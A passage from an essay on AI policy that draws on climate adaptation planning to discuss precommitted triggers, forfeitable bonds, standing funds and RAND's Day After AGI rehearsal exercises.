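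Karnofsky's warning about rigid promises still applies. A trigger written in 2026 may measure the wrong thing by 2028, and people who consider a rule unreasonable tend to obey its wording and ignore its purpose. A short hold limits the damage from a bad rule because officials have to examine the evidence before extending the hold. A trigger that imposed a permanent ban would need a much better signpost.

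Mengesha's bonds, which an organisation loses if it doesn't act on its own trigger, would have to be very large. Suppose acting on the trigger means a two-month delay that costs a company $1 billion, and the authority has a 50% chance of proving that the company ignored it. With a bond below $2 billion, the company would expect to lose less money by ignoring the trigger than by accepting the delay. A smaller bond would work only if losing it also damaged the company's reputation or its access to government contracts.

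### Standing funds

Money set aside in advance makes it easier to act on a trigger, because nobody has to win a budget dispute first. The Dutch Delta Programme has long-term funding, a legal basis and a planned evaluation every six years. Haasnoot and colleagues present it as an example of what helps governments carry out adaptive plans. It is one programme in a rich country with centuries of experience of flooding, so we can't tell from it which of these advantages matters most.

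People also notice when a later stage is unfunded. Planners on New Zealand's Hutt River showed residents how to spread flood measures over time, but residents asked for managed retreat in the near term because funding was available then and might not be later. Their choice was sensible even if staged planning would have been cheaper in theory, because an unfunded promise may not be kept when its trigger is reached.

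In AI policy, a standing fund could pay for emergency staff and secure testing, as Winter and Bullock want. It could also compensate hospitals or small firms that depend on a model when a regulator withdraws it. Those customers would otherwise have good reason to lobby against the withdrawal. Compensating the developer is harder to justify, since a company that expected payment would have less reason to make its model safe.

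### Rehearsal

RAND's Day After AGI exercises give people practice at deciding what to do when somebody claims a threshold has been crossed. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so groups averaged about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the US government for help.

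In these exercises, participants still had to judge, after the announcement, whether the company's claim was true, how long the government had to respond and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Their answers depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive lead wanted an aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

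A government would do better to have these arguments before a real announcement. It could decide who would check a company's claim, what data the company would have to provide and how quickly the checkers would report. The exercises are good evidence that such preparations are missing, since even experienced policymakers struggled without them.

The exercises are much weaker evidence that rehearsal makes people act. Participants could recommend an expensive response without paying for it, losing an election or angering a company, and the published results do not compare their later decisions with those of officials who never took part. Evidence from climate adaptation has a similar gap. Haasnoot and colleagues report that games helped New Zealand planners accept adaptive pathways, which is different from helping them act when a trigger is reached ten years later.

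RAND could test this more directly by giving half the groups an agreed trigger, a named decision-maker and a response with money already set aside. The other groups would face the same crisis without any of these. If the prepared groups still spent their two hours arguing about whether the trigger applied, a government would have good reason to make its response automatic.
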